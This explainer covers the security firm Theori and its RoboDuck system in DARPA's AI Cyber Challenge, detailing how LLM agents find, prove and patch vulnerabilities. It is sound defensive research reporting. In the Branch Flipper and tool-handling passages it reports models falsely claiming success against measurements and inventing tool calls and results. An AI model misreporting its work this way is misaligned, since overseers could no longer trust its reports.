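# Theori: the security firm, its entry in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and its AI tools

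## What is Theori, and why did a company of competition hackers turn to AI?

Theori is an offensive security company with offices in the United States and South Korea. Clients pay its staff to attack their software and networks to find weak points before criminals do. Hackers from Carnegie Mellon University founded the company in 2016, and its competition team, The Duck, shared in four straight wins at DEF CON, the most prestigious hacking contest. In August 2025, its program RoboDuck, which finds and repairs software flaws with no human involved, came third in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA with the health research agency ARPA-H. Two months later, Theori launched Xint, an AI security platform for paying customers.

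### From a student team to a company

The founders, Brian Pak (Park Se-joon in Korean) and Andrew Wesie, met as computer science students at Carnegie Mellon. In 2009 they started a hacking team there called Plaid Parliament of Pwning, or PPP. "Pwning" is hacker slang for taking control of a system. In *Meet the Brian Pak*, an interview on Theori's training site, Dreamhack, Pak recalls that when he began, a competition every couple of months felt frequent, and that he spent a lot of time afterwards tracking down material and teaching himself, because players did not yet share their solutions widely.

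Their first company, Kaprica Security, dates from 2011. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, credits Pak with inventing Kaprica's Skorpion charger, which could detect malicious software on an Android phone. Samsung bought part of Kaprica in 2016, according to the company history on Xint's website. Pak and Wesie founded Theori that year, with Pak as chief executive and Wesie as chief technology officer.

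According to its own timeline, Theori was founded in January 2016 and started its Korean subsidiary in September 2017. Naver, the South Korean internet company, invested a year later. In June 2022, Theori raised a larger sum, 20 billion won (then about $15.5 million). The investors included Hana Bank, the Silicon Valley firm K2G and Dunamu, which operates a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *US cybersecurity startup Theori cofounded by a Korean draws funding*. Theori calls this its seed round, although the company was six years old and already had an investor and many customers. The timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no later investment.

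By the time of that round, Theori had completed more than 100 projects for 50 large firms, including Google, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and LG Electronics, and had done research with DARPA and South Korea's Defence Ministry. Maeil Business Newspaper reported these figures, which presumably came from the company. In September 2022 Theori added ChainLight, an arm that monitors blockchains and audits smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move money.

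The head office in those years was in Austin, Texas, and Theori's *About Us* lists Seoul as the branch, but the business seems to be mainly in Korea. The customers that Xint names are Korean, including Kia, Hyundai Card and the foreign ministry, and the only address on Theori's *Awards & Achievements* page is in the Gangnam district of Seoul.

### Nine titles, four of them with Theori's team

DEF CON is a hacker convention that brings nearly 30,000 people to Las Vegas each year, and its capture the flag (CTF) contest goes back to 1996. Teams break into computer systems to read flags, which are strings of text they hand in for points.

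In the qualifying round the teams solve separate puzzles. The final is mostly attack and defence, and SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), by a member of the eighth-placed team, describes how it works. Each of the twelve teams has a machine that hosts several vulnerable programs. At regular intervals, called ticks, the organisers' system counts the flags that each team has stolen from the others and puts new ones in place. Teams also earn points for defending their own programs and keeping them fully working, so a team that switches off a vulnerable program forfeits points. Teams record the network traffic and replay attacks that rivals have used on them. They can also see and copy each other's patches, and some teams have planted back doors in their patches to catch those who copy them. Teams also score in two side events: King of the Hill, in which they compete over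 several rounds for the best solution to a changing task, and LiveCTF, a livestreamed knockout between single players.

PPP won this contest in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017 and 2019. It won again every year from 2022 to 2025 as part of Maple Mallard Magistrates, a joint team with The Duck and Maple Bacon, the student team of the University of British Columbia (UBC). More than 2,300 teams tried to qualify in 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*.

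Everyone involved counts these wins generously. Carnegie Mellon credits all nine to PPP. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean White Hat Hacker Teams Win Again at DEF CON* reported that South Korea's science ministry listed the coalition among four "domestic teams" that had done well in 2025. Theori advertises Xint as the work of the team behind nine championships, and the company's list of awards begins with a second place at DEF CON in 2012, four years before it existed. It is fair to credit Pak personally with all nine titles, but Theori's own team won four, each jointly with two university teams.

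The coalition's run ended without a defeat because it bid to organise the contest and won a fixed four-year term, under the new name Benevolent Bureau of Birds (UBC, 2026). It set the challenges in August 2026, including one to protect a Netscape browser from 1994. A team called Blue Water won with 578,103 points, more than 120,000 ahead of the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine participants on the team.

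Blue Water had also caused a stir in 2025, when it came second overall but won LiveCTF. In three of its five LiveCTF matches, an AI agent solved the challenge on its own. At one point, the human player was still working on a problem after the agent had submitted the flag. According to SRLabs, some players felt this bordered on cheating, though it broke no rule.

### Dreamhack

Much of what Pak had to piece together as a student is now on Dreamhack, the training platform Theori opened in April 2020. He was unsure that anyone would come. The company let in about 100 people for the first test, the number soon doubled, and a waiting list formed. Dreamhack teaches web hacking, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography, digital forensics and other subjects through lectures and "wargames", practice problems in which the learner attacks a real but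 isolated system. Dreamhack's *The Most Effective Way to Grow as a Hacker* reports over 1,500 wargames and 85,000 users. The user count is the company's own and does not separate active learners from people who once opened an account.

Dreamhack's *Strengthening security capabilities* describes a version for organisations, available since 2021, that lets companies, public bodies and schools follow their learners' progress and hold private contests. The courses range from beginners' web hacking to cloud and browser security. Dreamhack also publishes an account from a school where the students run the programme themselves. Individual users did not need a paid subscription until May 2025. Pak calls that change a hard decision, because the site was meant to make the field easier to enter, but says the platform could not have lasted without the income.

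In testimonials on the site, users say there are few other places to practise in Korean. Public institutions rely on Theori too. KITRI, which runs South Korea's state training programme for young security experts, held the final of a 2025 student contest on the platform (the rules are in Dreamhack's *2025 사이버가디언즈 CTF*). On 31 October 2026, the Education Ministry and the telecoms company LG Uplus joined with Theori's Korean arm to train teenagers in security, ZDNet Korea reported (박, 2026, *LGU+, 교육부·티오리한국과 청소년 보안인재 육성*).

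Learners on Dreamhack have begun to ask what the exercises are for, now that AI can solve difficult ones. Pak answers that a person who understands the problem gets more out of the AI, since someone has to supply the context and check the result.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The basic terms are easiest to explain on a small example, here an invented one. A photo-sharing server accepts captions over the network. Each message starts with a two-byte number that gives the length of the caption, and the text follows. The server has 64 bytes of memory ready for the text, and its code does this:

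```
n = read_length(message);        /* the sender chooses this number */
copy(caption, message.text, n);  /* caption has room for 64 bytes  */
```

The code never checks whether `n` is larger than 64, so a sender who puts 500 in the length field makes the server write 436 bytes past the end of the 64-byte space, over whatever is next to it in memory. This can crash the server or, if the message is carefully built, overwrite data that controls what the program does next and let the sender take over the machine. A flaw like this is a vulnerability, and it is called a zero-day while the server's maintainers don't know about it.

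Fuzzing is the crude way to find the flaw. The tester writes a harness, a small program that feeds an input directly to the caption code, and runs it on huge numbers of generated messages to see which cause a crash. Only 65 of the 65,536 numbers that fit into two bytes are safe (0 to 64), so a fuzzer would find the flaw almost at once. But suppose each message also carries a four-byte checksum, and the server drops any message whose checksum is wrong. A random message would then get through about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a simple fuzzer might run for days and find nothing.

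Static analysis does not have this difficulty, because it reads the code without running it. A tool can follow `n` from the network to the copy and warn that there is no check in between. But it can raise false alarms. If another function, three files away, already rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, the warning is wrong, and somebody has to read all of that code to find out. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) describes the same problem: removing a length check can be safe or unsafe, depending on the rest of the program.

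A proof of vulnerability (PoV) shows that the bug is real. Here it is a message, with 500 in the length field and a correct checksum, that crashes the server whenever someone sends it. The patch is a single line that rejects any message in which `n` exceeds 64. A patch that rejected every caption would also stop the crash, but it would make the program useless, so a tester runs the PoV again to confirm the fix and then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that it still works.

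An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until the task is done. On the caption server, an agent could look up every function that leads to the copy, read how the server computes its checksum and write a message that passes, which the fuzzer could not do. It could then run the message, read the crash report and draft the patch. But language models also report flaws that do not exist, and the best guard against that is an input that actually crashes the program.

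### Why Theori turned to AI, and what the contest demanded

Theori became interested in automation before the contest because it was short of people. When the company raised money in 2022, it planned an automated security service that it could offer at lower prices. Pak says that the firm sometimes has too few people for its work, even with many skilled hackers on staff, and that he then steps in himself. According to Xint's marketing, by 2025 AI was also producing code faster than human testers could examine it. That claim is promotional, but it is consistent with the company's earlier plans. The first test version of Xint appeared in May 2024, three months before RoboDuck first competed.

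On 2 December 2026, Pak told an audience in Seoul that AI has made attacks so cheap that every organisation is now a target, as 박 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *박세준 티오리 대표 "AI 공격 비용 하락, 이젠 모두가 표적"*. He also said that Theori is training a Korean security model by having it solve hacking problems. In September, Theori had joined a government project to build such a model, as 김 (2026) reported for the same site in *티오리, 'AI 보안 특파모' 개발 참여…'진트' 노하우 녹여낸다*.

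DARPA wanted AIxCC entrants to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human involvement. Its similar 2016 contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, used hundreds of programs written for the contest by its organisers. AIxCC used real open-source projects, some with up to a gigabyte of source code. In the qualifying round of August 2024, only flaws introduced by recent changes to a project counted. For each flaw, the system had to supply an input that triggered it, the change that introduced it and the type of security check that would fail. A patch had to compile and pass both public and hidden tests.

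Each system had four hours per project, three moderately powerful machines and $100 to spend on language models. Theori's engineers worked out that feeding the Linux kernel once through the cheapest available model would cost about $130, so a system could not just give a model all the code and ask it to find the bugs.

These terms appealed to Theori, which audits code for a living, because requiring a working input for every finding meant a successful system would not waste its analysts' time on false alarms. Theori still entered late, and could spare only two employees. It skipped the track for which DARPA offered funding because it did not yet know enough about the contest to write a proposal it believed in. Instead, it sent a draft to the open track shortly before that track closed at the end of April 2024.

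Theori's people had spent a decade competing in DEF CON finals, where they found, exploited and patched flaws under time pressure, and the company already had a team working on AI. It also employed members of the team that had won the Cyber Grand Challenge, ForAllSecure, a company from Carnegie Mellon. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, beat six others over 95 rounds even though it broke down and scored zero in a number of the later ones, according to Techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*. In their account of the 2024 round, Theori's engineers put robustness perhaps above everything else, because a system that stops working scores nothing, however good it is at finding bugs, and nobody is allowed to restart it.

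## How does RoboDuck find, prove and repair a flaw without human help?

RoboDuck uses language models for every step, from spotting a suspicious line of code to writing the patch, with fuzzing and static analysis as backup. *Building Effective LLM Agents* (Theori, 2025) acknowledges that a more obvious plan is to have a fuzzer find the crashes and a model write the patches. Theori's staff, who included veterans of Mayhem, could have built that. Theori's overview of the system (2025) gives three reasons for relying on models instead: it was the most exciting approach, the system would improve without extra work as the models did, and agents already looked promising on security tasks when DARPA announced the contest in 2023. The system benefited from better models even during the contest, since the version in the 2025 final used Claude Sonnet 4, which did not exist when Theori entered.

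That version is built around bug candidates, which are suspected flaws with short descriptions, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of all seven finalists' code. RoboDuck collects thousands of candidates, discards most of them, and tries to prove and repair the rest. Points for a finding shrank by up to half as a challenge's deadline approached, so RoboDuck often pays for several attempts at once to save time.

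### Finding candidates

One source of candidate flaws is Infer, an open-source static analyser from Meta. Infer tracks the values that variables can take from function to function and generally reports any operation it cannot prove safe. In FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, it reported a line that subtracts one 32-bit number from another. Infer had no information about either number's value, so it could not rule out an integer overflow, in which the result does not fit into 32 bits. The report did not show whether anyone could trigger the overflow.

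About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms by Theori's criteria. Infer also missed real flaws because its overflow checks had bugs, some of which Theori's engineers fixed. It has to observe how a project compiles, which was easy to arrange for C, but Theori didn't use Infer for Java.

Language models also read the code. Letting an agent explore a whole project would cost too much, so each model reads a piece of code once and lists suspected flaws. In one mode, the model is given a single function with little context, which is enough to notice the caption server's unchecked copy but not a length check elsewhere. In the other, it is given several whole files that RoboDuck selects because they probably belong together. Each mode uses two different models. The models found several bugs that the traditional tools had missed, but they also raised many false alarms, as those tools did.

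In delta mode, only one change to the code matters, so RoboDuck can use agents to look for flaws. One reads the complete change, and a second reads a version without the parts that probably do not affect the compiled program. For each flaw, the agent has to name the function and file, describe the cause and state the conditions for a crash. Theori included the conditions mainly to make the model consider whether any input could trigger the flaw. In a published example, the agent found all three flaws in a change to the web server nginx and raised no false alarms.

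Fuzzers run in the background, starting from sample inputs that Theori collected before the contest. When they get stuck at obstacles like the caption server's checksum, an agent called Branch Flipper tries to get them past. Kim's *Branch Flipper*, a technical report from Theori, explains that the system looks for places where a function that some input has reached calls one that no input has reached. Early on, there can be more than 10,000 such places an hour, so the system first gives the fuzzer time to get through by itself, then prioritizes the places that would open up the most new code.

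The agent starts with an input that already reaches the first function. RoboDuck decodes this input into named fields, and the agent writes a Python script that produces a changed version. If the new input fails, RoboDuck shows the agent which lines near the target the program did execute. Models sometimes claimed that they had succeeded and that the measurement was wrong, so the system requires at least one more try whenever the measurement shows a failure.

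In a 24-hour test on 12 projects, 21 of 116 attempts succeeded. Branch Flipper helped more with producing proofs. On 18 known bugs, RoboDuck's agents produced a working PoV for 12 without it and 15 with it, and the total cost fell from $17 to $11. The runs with Branch Flipper had four new successes and one new failure. The sample is small, so some of the gain could be luck.

When a fuzzer causes a crash, the flaw is proven but still unexplained. RoboDuck groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, then by whether an existing patch stops them. An agent describes the remaining crashes and checks whether they match known candidate flaws.

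### Filtering out the false alarms

A scan can yield tens of thousands of reports. RoboDuck first shows each one to a model that must answer with a single word, "likely" or "unlikely", and then uses the probability the model gives to each word to decide which reports to examine first. If the model answers "likely" to two reports, with a probability of 95% for one and 55% for the other, the 95% report comes first. The probabilities vary a little when the same model gets the same question again, so RoboDuck takes several samples to produce a score between 0 and 1.

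An agent then investigates the highest-scoring 20% of reports, or as many as the task's budget allows. It reads the surrounding code, traces the path from the harness to the suspected flaw, and either rejects the report or adds detail to it. Theori says scoring a report costs about $0.001 and investigating one costs about $0.50. For 10,000 reports, scoring costs about $10 and investigating the top 2,000 costs about $1,000. Investigating all of them would cost about $5,000.

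The contest gave each team $50,000 to spend on models for 53 challenge projects, about $940 per project, so even $1,010 would have been slightly above the average. Keeping only the top fifth of reports saves money, but a real flaw that scores below that goes no further unless a fuzzer happens to hit it. The agent also still has to reject most of the reports it receives. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, about ten would be real, and even if all ten made the top fifth, the agent would have to pick them out of 2,000.

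For a practice round, the organisers hid a back door in FreeRDP, in code full of one-letter names and random comments. It copied data from the network into memory and ran it as a program. In notes that RoboDuck did not see, the organisers wrote that they expected systems to find the flaw hard to understand and demonstrate. According to Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), a model flagged it as a back door on reading the code. The report received the maximum score, and scoring it cost $0.004. An agent running on OpenAI's small model o4-mini then investigated the flaw, at a cost of about $0.80, and listed the bytes that a message needs to open the back door. Another agent used this list to crash FreeRDP.

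### Proving the flaw

A harness accepts only a string of bytes, and models are bad at writing those directly. RoboDuck therefore has an agent write an input encoder for each harness, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the right bytes. For the caption server with a checksum, it might look like this:

```
def encode(length, text):
    body = two_bytes(length) + text
    return body + checksum(body)
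```

To attack the server, an agent can now ask for a length of 500 and 500 letters, and the encoder fills in the checksum. The agent that writes the encoder tests it separately by putting in a known value and using a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program, to check whether the value arrives in the right variable. RoboDuck then reuses the encoder for every later attempt on that harness. Encoders don't help with some harnesses. For example, one for the compression library Zstandard uses the input only to start a random number generator, so the input has no meaningful fields to fill in.

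The agent that writes the PoV cannot read the source code or use the debugger directly. Instead, one helper agent searches the code to answer its questions, and another runs failed inputs in the debugger and explains what went wrong. This keeps the main agent's context (the text a model works from) short, since long contexts make models less reliable. Three copies of the PoV agent work on each candidate at the same time, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 and OpenAI's o3. As soon as one causes a crash, RoboDuck stops the other two. RoboDuck also passes the agents' inputs to the fuzzers, which sometimes find a crash from one of them before the agents do.

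Choosing the agents' tools took more time than any other part of building them. An agent with an ordinary command line can, in theory, do everything it needs to, but a search for the word "main" in the Linux kernel returns 9 megabytes of text, far more than a model can process. The helper that answers questions about code instead has three narrow tools, which show the definition of a name, list the places that mention it, and display about 50 lines around a given line. If a search finds too much, the tool returns an error with an instruction to be more specific.

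The models also needed different handling. Claude models handled long lists of rules well, while o4-mini sometimes kept working after it had its answer, so RoboDuck tells it to finish once the context passes a certain length. Some small models made up entire tool calls and their results. For about a third of its agents, Theori used a setting that forces the model to call a real tool at every step. After the PoV agent has failed several times, RoboDuck tells it to think of three possible reasons and test each one in the debugger.

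Theori published a recording of a test run on the integer overflow in FreeRDP. The run started from little more than Infer's report. The agent asked what the flaw was and which harness could reach it, and it obtained an encoder, which did very little in this case. It noted that writing the full connection message by hand would be complex and asked, without success, for existing test cases to modify. It then tried a minimal input.

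The debugging helper reported that this input never reached the suspect function. An earlier function requires an identifier from a conferencing standard, and the input did not contain it in the right form. The helper's report also showed where the identifier belonged. Several questions to the source-code helper went unanswered because it had used up its allowed number of steps, and the agent usually got round this by asking a simpler question. After 40 minutes and about $4.25, the agent had an input that triggered the overflow.

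This was a real bug, which FreeRDP's developers had fixed after the organisers copied the code. Theori's fuzzers had never found it, despite running for many hours on many processors. RoboDuck had spotted it in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it, so the recorded run is one of its more successful ones.

Other recordings show agents changing their plans. One agent had to prove that a zip archive could make Apache Tika, which extracts text from files, use a path outside the intended folder. Tika handled zip files safely, and the agent failed repeatedly. It then switched to a different harness and to tar archives, and its first attempt after that worked.

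### Repairing it

RoboDuck starts work on the patch and the PoV at the same time. The patching agent, which Theori mostly wrote in mid-2024, works much like today's coding assistants. It describes its changes as a diff, a standard format that lists which lines to remove and add. Models handle the format well but often get the line numbers wrong, so RoboDuck compares the diff with the file to work out where each change was meant to go. This can fail when a file contains similar passages. In a run on nginx, the agent's patch failed several times for this reason, and the agent eventually split it into four smaller ones.

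Whenever an agent or a fuzzer finds a new input that triggers the flaw, RoboDuck runs the patched program on it. If the program still crashes, the patching agent starts again with that input as a test. This happened with a flaw in the database engine SQLite, where the first patch was ready before the PoV and turned out to be incomplete. For a second flaw in the same part of SQLite, the first patch worked. Both flaws were real, and SQLite's developers fixed them on 5 August 2025.

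RoboDuck also submits patches for candidate flaws it has not proved. A patch was worth up to six points and a PoV up to two, and some flaws are easy to see but hard to trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck waits at least 45 minutes for a PoV before submitting such a patch, and holds back if too few of its proven patches have succeeded. According to *AIxCC finals*, a comparison published just before the results by Trail of Bits, a rival finalist, Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for each confirmed one. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta submitted none. Without a crash to test against, RoboDuck has little way to catch a bad patch, and wrong submissions lost Theori points in the final.

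RoboDuck also checks SARIF reports from the organisers against its candidates. If no candidate matches a report, RoboDuck calls the report false, but it changes its answer if new evidence appears.

### The scaffolding

The main failures Theori had to fix came from the code that connects all these parts. A single Python program ran the whole system, with thousands of jobs in progress at once, and rationed access to the models and machines. The system had to compile each project in several versions: one for the debugger, one that records which lines run, one for Infer, one for each type of error check, and one for every attempted patch. This heavy work ran on a separate, fixed set of machines, which Theori chose over adding machines on demand because it was more predictable.

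Agents can also hide such faults. The FreeRDP run succeeded even though one of its helpers kept failing, and Theori concluded that success alone does not show that a system is working properly. The notes to CTF Radiooo's July 2025 interview with the team, *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission*, list possible brittleness among the system's challenges.

### The code release, and a claim to be unique

Theori released RoboDuck's code in August 2025. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to it and to the other six finalists' systems. The repository, `theori-io/aixcc-afc-archive`, contains everything that ran in the final, but not all of Theori's internal testing code. Its licence is probably the permissive MIT License, whose text is in an appendix to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

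The release is more a historical record than a usable product. Theori offers no support or bug fixes, made the repository read-only on 6 February 2026, and warns that the program can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour. Some parts depend on files that outsiders may not be able to get. Theori asks anyone who wants to run such a system commercially to contact the company, which announced a successor, Xint Code, in December 2025. The technical write-ups and recorded runs are easier to learn from, although Theori selected the published runs from over a hundred gigabytes of logs.

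All seven systems are public, and Zhang and colleagues found agents that write PoVs in five of them: those of Theori, Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, a team based at Texas A&M University. Theori was therefore wrong when it wrote on 8 August 2025 that no other team had models write PoVs directly. It also wrote that only RoboDuck had a full pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing or similar techniques. Several of the researchers belonged to rival teams, but they based their findings on the code that each team had submitted, and at least two experts reviewed each system.

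The second statement is also incorrect. Fuzzing Brain's models also identify suspected flaws and write inputs to trigger them, alongside ordinary fuzzing. Trail of Bits estimated from interviews that about 90% of that team's PoVs came directly from AI reasoning. Theori could not yet have read Fuzzing Brain's code, which was not due for release under the AIxCC schedule until 10 August, but the interviews were already public.

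RoboDuck still differs from its rivals in how it selects candidates and how much it leaves to agents. Zhang and colleagues single out its use of word probabilities as a measure of confidence that takes little computation; the finalists Shellphish and Lacrosse instead combined votes from several tools or models. Zhang and colleagues also call RoboDuck's architecture the most agentic of the seven. The other four teams with PoV-writing agents gave them specific advice for each type of flaw, whereas Theori's agents had to work out the attack from the code, the debugger and the candidate's description.

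## Why did RoboDuck finish third, and what did the contest measure?

RoboDuck lost second place by submitting too many bad patches. Before deductions for inaccuracy, it was seven points ahead of Trail of Bits. It also almost stopped scoring partway through the final. Several rivals broke down too, so the ranking is a poor guide to how good each system was at finding flaws.

### An unconfirmed first place in 2024

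DARPA received nearly 40 systems for the qualifying round and ran each on altered versions of the same five open-source projects: the Linux kernel, nginx, SQLite, Apache Tika and Jenkins. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven teams advanced to the final and received $2 million each to develop their systems.

A month later, Theori wrote that RoboDuck had come first, with the most achievements and the most classes of bug. DARPA listed the seven teams alphabetically and gave no scores. Trail of Bits (2024) was still waiting for detailed results just after the event. Theori published a comparison of the bugs each team had found, so it evidently had some data on its rivals. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from Theori itself.

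In that round, a system could patch only flaws that it had triggered itself, which disadvantaged teams that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. For the final, the organisers accepted patches without a PoV, which allowed RoboDuck to submit its unproven patches. They tested each patch against every working PoV for the same flaw, including those from rival teams.

### How the final worked

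The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted 142.7 hours, or about six days. It had 48 challenges made from 24 projects, with 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, according to Zhang and colleagues. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to keep language models from relying on memorised flaws. Sixteen challenges covered a whole codebase (full mode), and the other 32 covered a change to the code (delta mode). *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its winning system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), says the systems had twelve hours for each full-mode challenge and six for each delta-mode one. Besides the $50,000 for language models, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing.

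A flaw counted only if an input to one of the harnesses supplied with the challenge could crash the program. Five more challenges had no harnesses, but they did not affect the score. The contest therefore did not measure whether a system could set up its own tests for unfamiliar software.

A correct verdict on a SARIF report (a static-analysis warning that might be false) was worth 1 point, compared with 2 for a PoV and 6 for a patch. Because a patch lost value steadily towards the deadline, one submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points. Systems could also submit a bundle, which links a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report about the same flaw. A correct bundle added up to 7 points, and a wrong one subtracted as many points as it would have added if correct.

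Finally, DARPA multiplied a team's total on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

```
multiplier = 1 - (1 - r)^4
```

Here *r* is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were correct. A few incorrect submissions barely lower the score, but many can remove most of a challenge's points. Suppose a system immediately submits a correct PoV, patch and bundle for one flaw, worth 12 points in total. If it also submits one bad patch, *r* is 3/4, the multiplier is 0.996 and the score is 11.95. With nine bad patches, *r* is 1/4 and the score falls to 8.2. With 27, it falls to 4.1.

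A patch counted as wrong if it did not compile, fixed no known flaw, or was surplus, such as a second working patch for the same flaw. Extra PoVs for one flaw carried no penalty. When a system revised its verdict on a SARIF report, the earlier answer counted as wrong, so RoboDuck's practice of correcting its verdicts counted against it.

### Second place, lost to bad patches

The points in each category come from the slides *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA. These are the points before the accuracy deduction. The deduction in this table is their sum minus the final score.

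| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Deduction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
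| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Before the deduction, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind Trail of Bits. If Theori had avoided just over half of that loss, it would have finished second and won $3 million (Trail of Bits, 2025) instead of $1.5 million.

RoboDuck found more of the planted flaws than Trail of Bits, 34 against 28, and produced about as many correct patches. Zhang and colleagues counted 63 patches from Theori, of which 31.7% were correct, and 24 from Trail of Bits, of which 79.2% were correct. Theori therefore had 20 correct patches and 43 incorrect ones, while Trail of Bits had 19 and 5. Of Theori's 55 proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), 61.8% were correct.

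Most of the bad submissions came in bursts on a few challenges. The researchers think the bad patches probably arose because RoboDuck generated many in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Two of its candidates can be the same flaw. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug each worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they knew of, but RoboDuck had no such step.

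Bad patches also hurt the bundle score, the one category in which Trail of Bits led Theori before the deduction. Two of Theori's 19 bundles were wrong. Across all teams, seven of the eight wrong bundles failed because their patches did not work.

It is unclear how many of the 43 bad patches were for unproven flaws. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches for such flaws. Because of RoboDuck's 45-minute wait, those three patches could have earned at most about 17 points, roughly as much as the whole accuracy deduction. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without a PoV, but the team decided against it after long debate and tests on its own benchmark.

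Team Atlanta's account overstates how much of its score Theori lost to inaccurate submissions. It bases the accuracy multiplier on Theori's overall share of correct submissions, 44.4%, which gives a loss of nearly 10%. The organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, and the actual loss was 7.2%.

### The stall after the fourth phase

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one challenge in the third phase triggered both stalls. It used Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses. Each compiled harness took up about 20.9 gigabytes, so a single build needed about 1 terabyte of disk space. RoboDuck's extra builds must have added to the load.

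RoboDuck also seems to have failed to clean up properly, since its logs show it was still querying language models about first-phase challenges during the third phase. The researchers call these explanations only the most likely hypotheses, because each team chose which logs to send to the organisers. Theori's spending also fits an early stop, since it used less than a quarter of its computing budget and of its model budget.

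The stall came at a bad time because 21 of the 63 planted flaws were in three projects that appeared in the third phase or later: Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd. A system had to keep running until then to collect these points. The organisers had made most of these flaws easy to find by fuzzing, because they wanted to test how well the systems wrote patches and recognised duplicates.

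RoboDuck ran from a single program, while Team Atlanta gave each challenge its own machines so that a failure on one would not stop the others. Team Atlanta also used several bug-finding systems that worked largely independently. But hours before the deadline, the team discovered that its system would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in their project names. The team fixed the fault, although the names in the final turned out not to have that prefix.

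Other finalists had worse problems. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoV score but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

### Java and value for money

Outages can only lower a score, so a high score is better evidence about a system than a low one. RoboDuck's best result was in Java, where it earned 31.6 points for PoVs after the accuracy deduction, more than any other system. Fuzzing Brain had 29.7 and Team Atlanta 27.0. Part of this lead may be because Team Atlanta's system broke down without warning on every challenge from Apache POI. This library for Microsoft Office files contained seven of the 23 Java flaws.

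The result is still good evidence for Theori's reliance on language models. In the researchers' own tests, plain fuzzing found only four of the Java flaws, and RoboDuck did not have Infer for Java, so much of its Java bug-finding probably depended on the models.

Theori also got the most for its money. It spent $31,800 and earned 6.63 points per $1,000, compared with 5.54 for Trail of Bits and 3.80 for Team Atlanta. Each correct patch cost Theori about $1,600, against about $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. DARPA gave RoboDuck its "Thrifty" award for spending the least per patched flaw. But teams earned no points for unspent money, and low spending can also mean that a system stalled.

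In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Carney made a similar point about the whole ranking. He said the scoreboard accurately recorded how the teams had performed but did not represent their potential or even their current capability.

### How hard were the flaws?

All seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the 2024 semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%, but systems then had less than a ninth as much to spend on models per project. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, so some accounts give 77% and 61% instead. No single system found as many flaws as the seven combined; Team Atlanta's found 43.

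The average patch took 45 minutes, and DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at $152, where a task is any PoV, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle. The teams spent about $359,000, enough for some 2,400 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues, who exclude duplicates, count only about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. DARPA's figure presumably includes many repeated PoVs.

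Zhang and colleagues often could not tell from the logs whether a system missed a flaw because it lacked the ability to find it or because something had broken, so they tested how hard the flaws were. They ran ordinary fuzzers three times on each vulnerable harness, for up to six hours each time, and found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C. To test repairs, they used a simple agent that searches the code and writes a patch, and gave it a working PoV and crash report for each flaw. It fixed 31. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33 under the same conditions.

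They conclude from this that a system that applied these basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three. But the tests were easier than the contest, because the fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, the agents did not have to find anything, and a success in any of the three runs counted.

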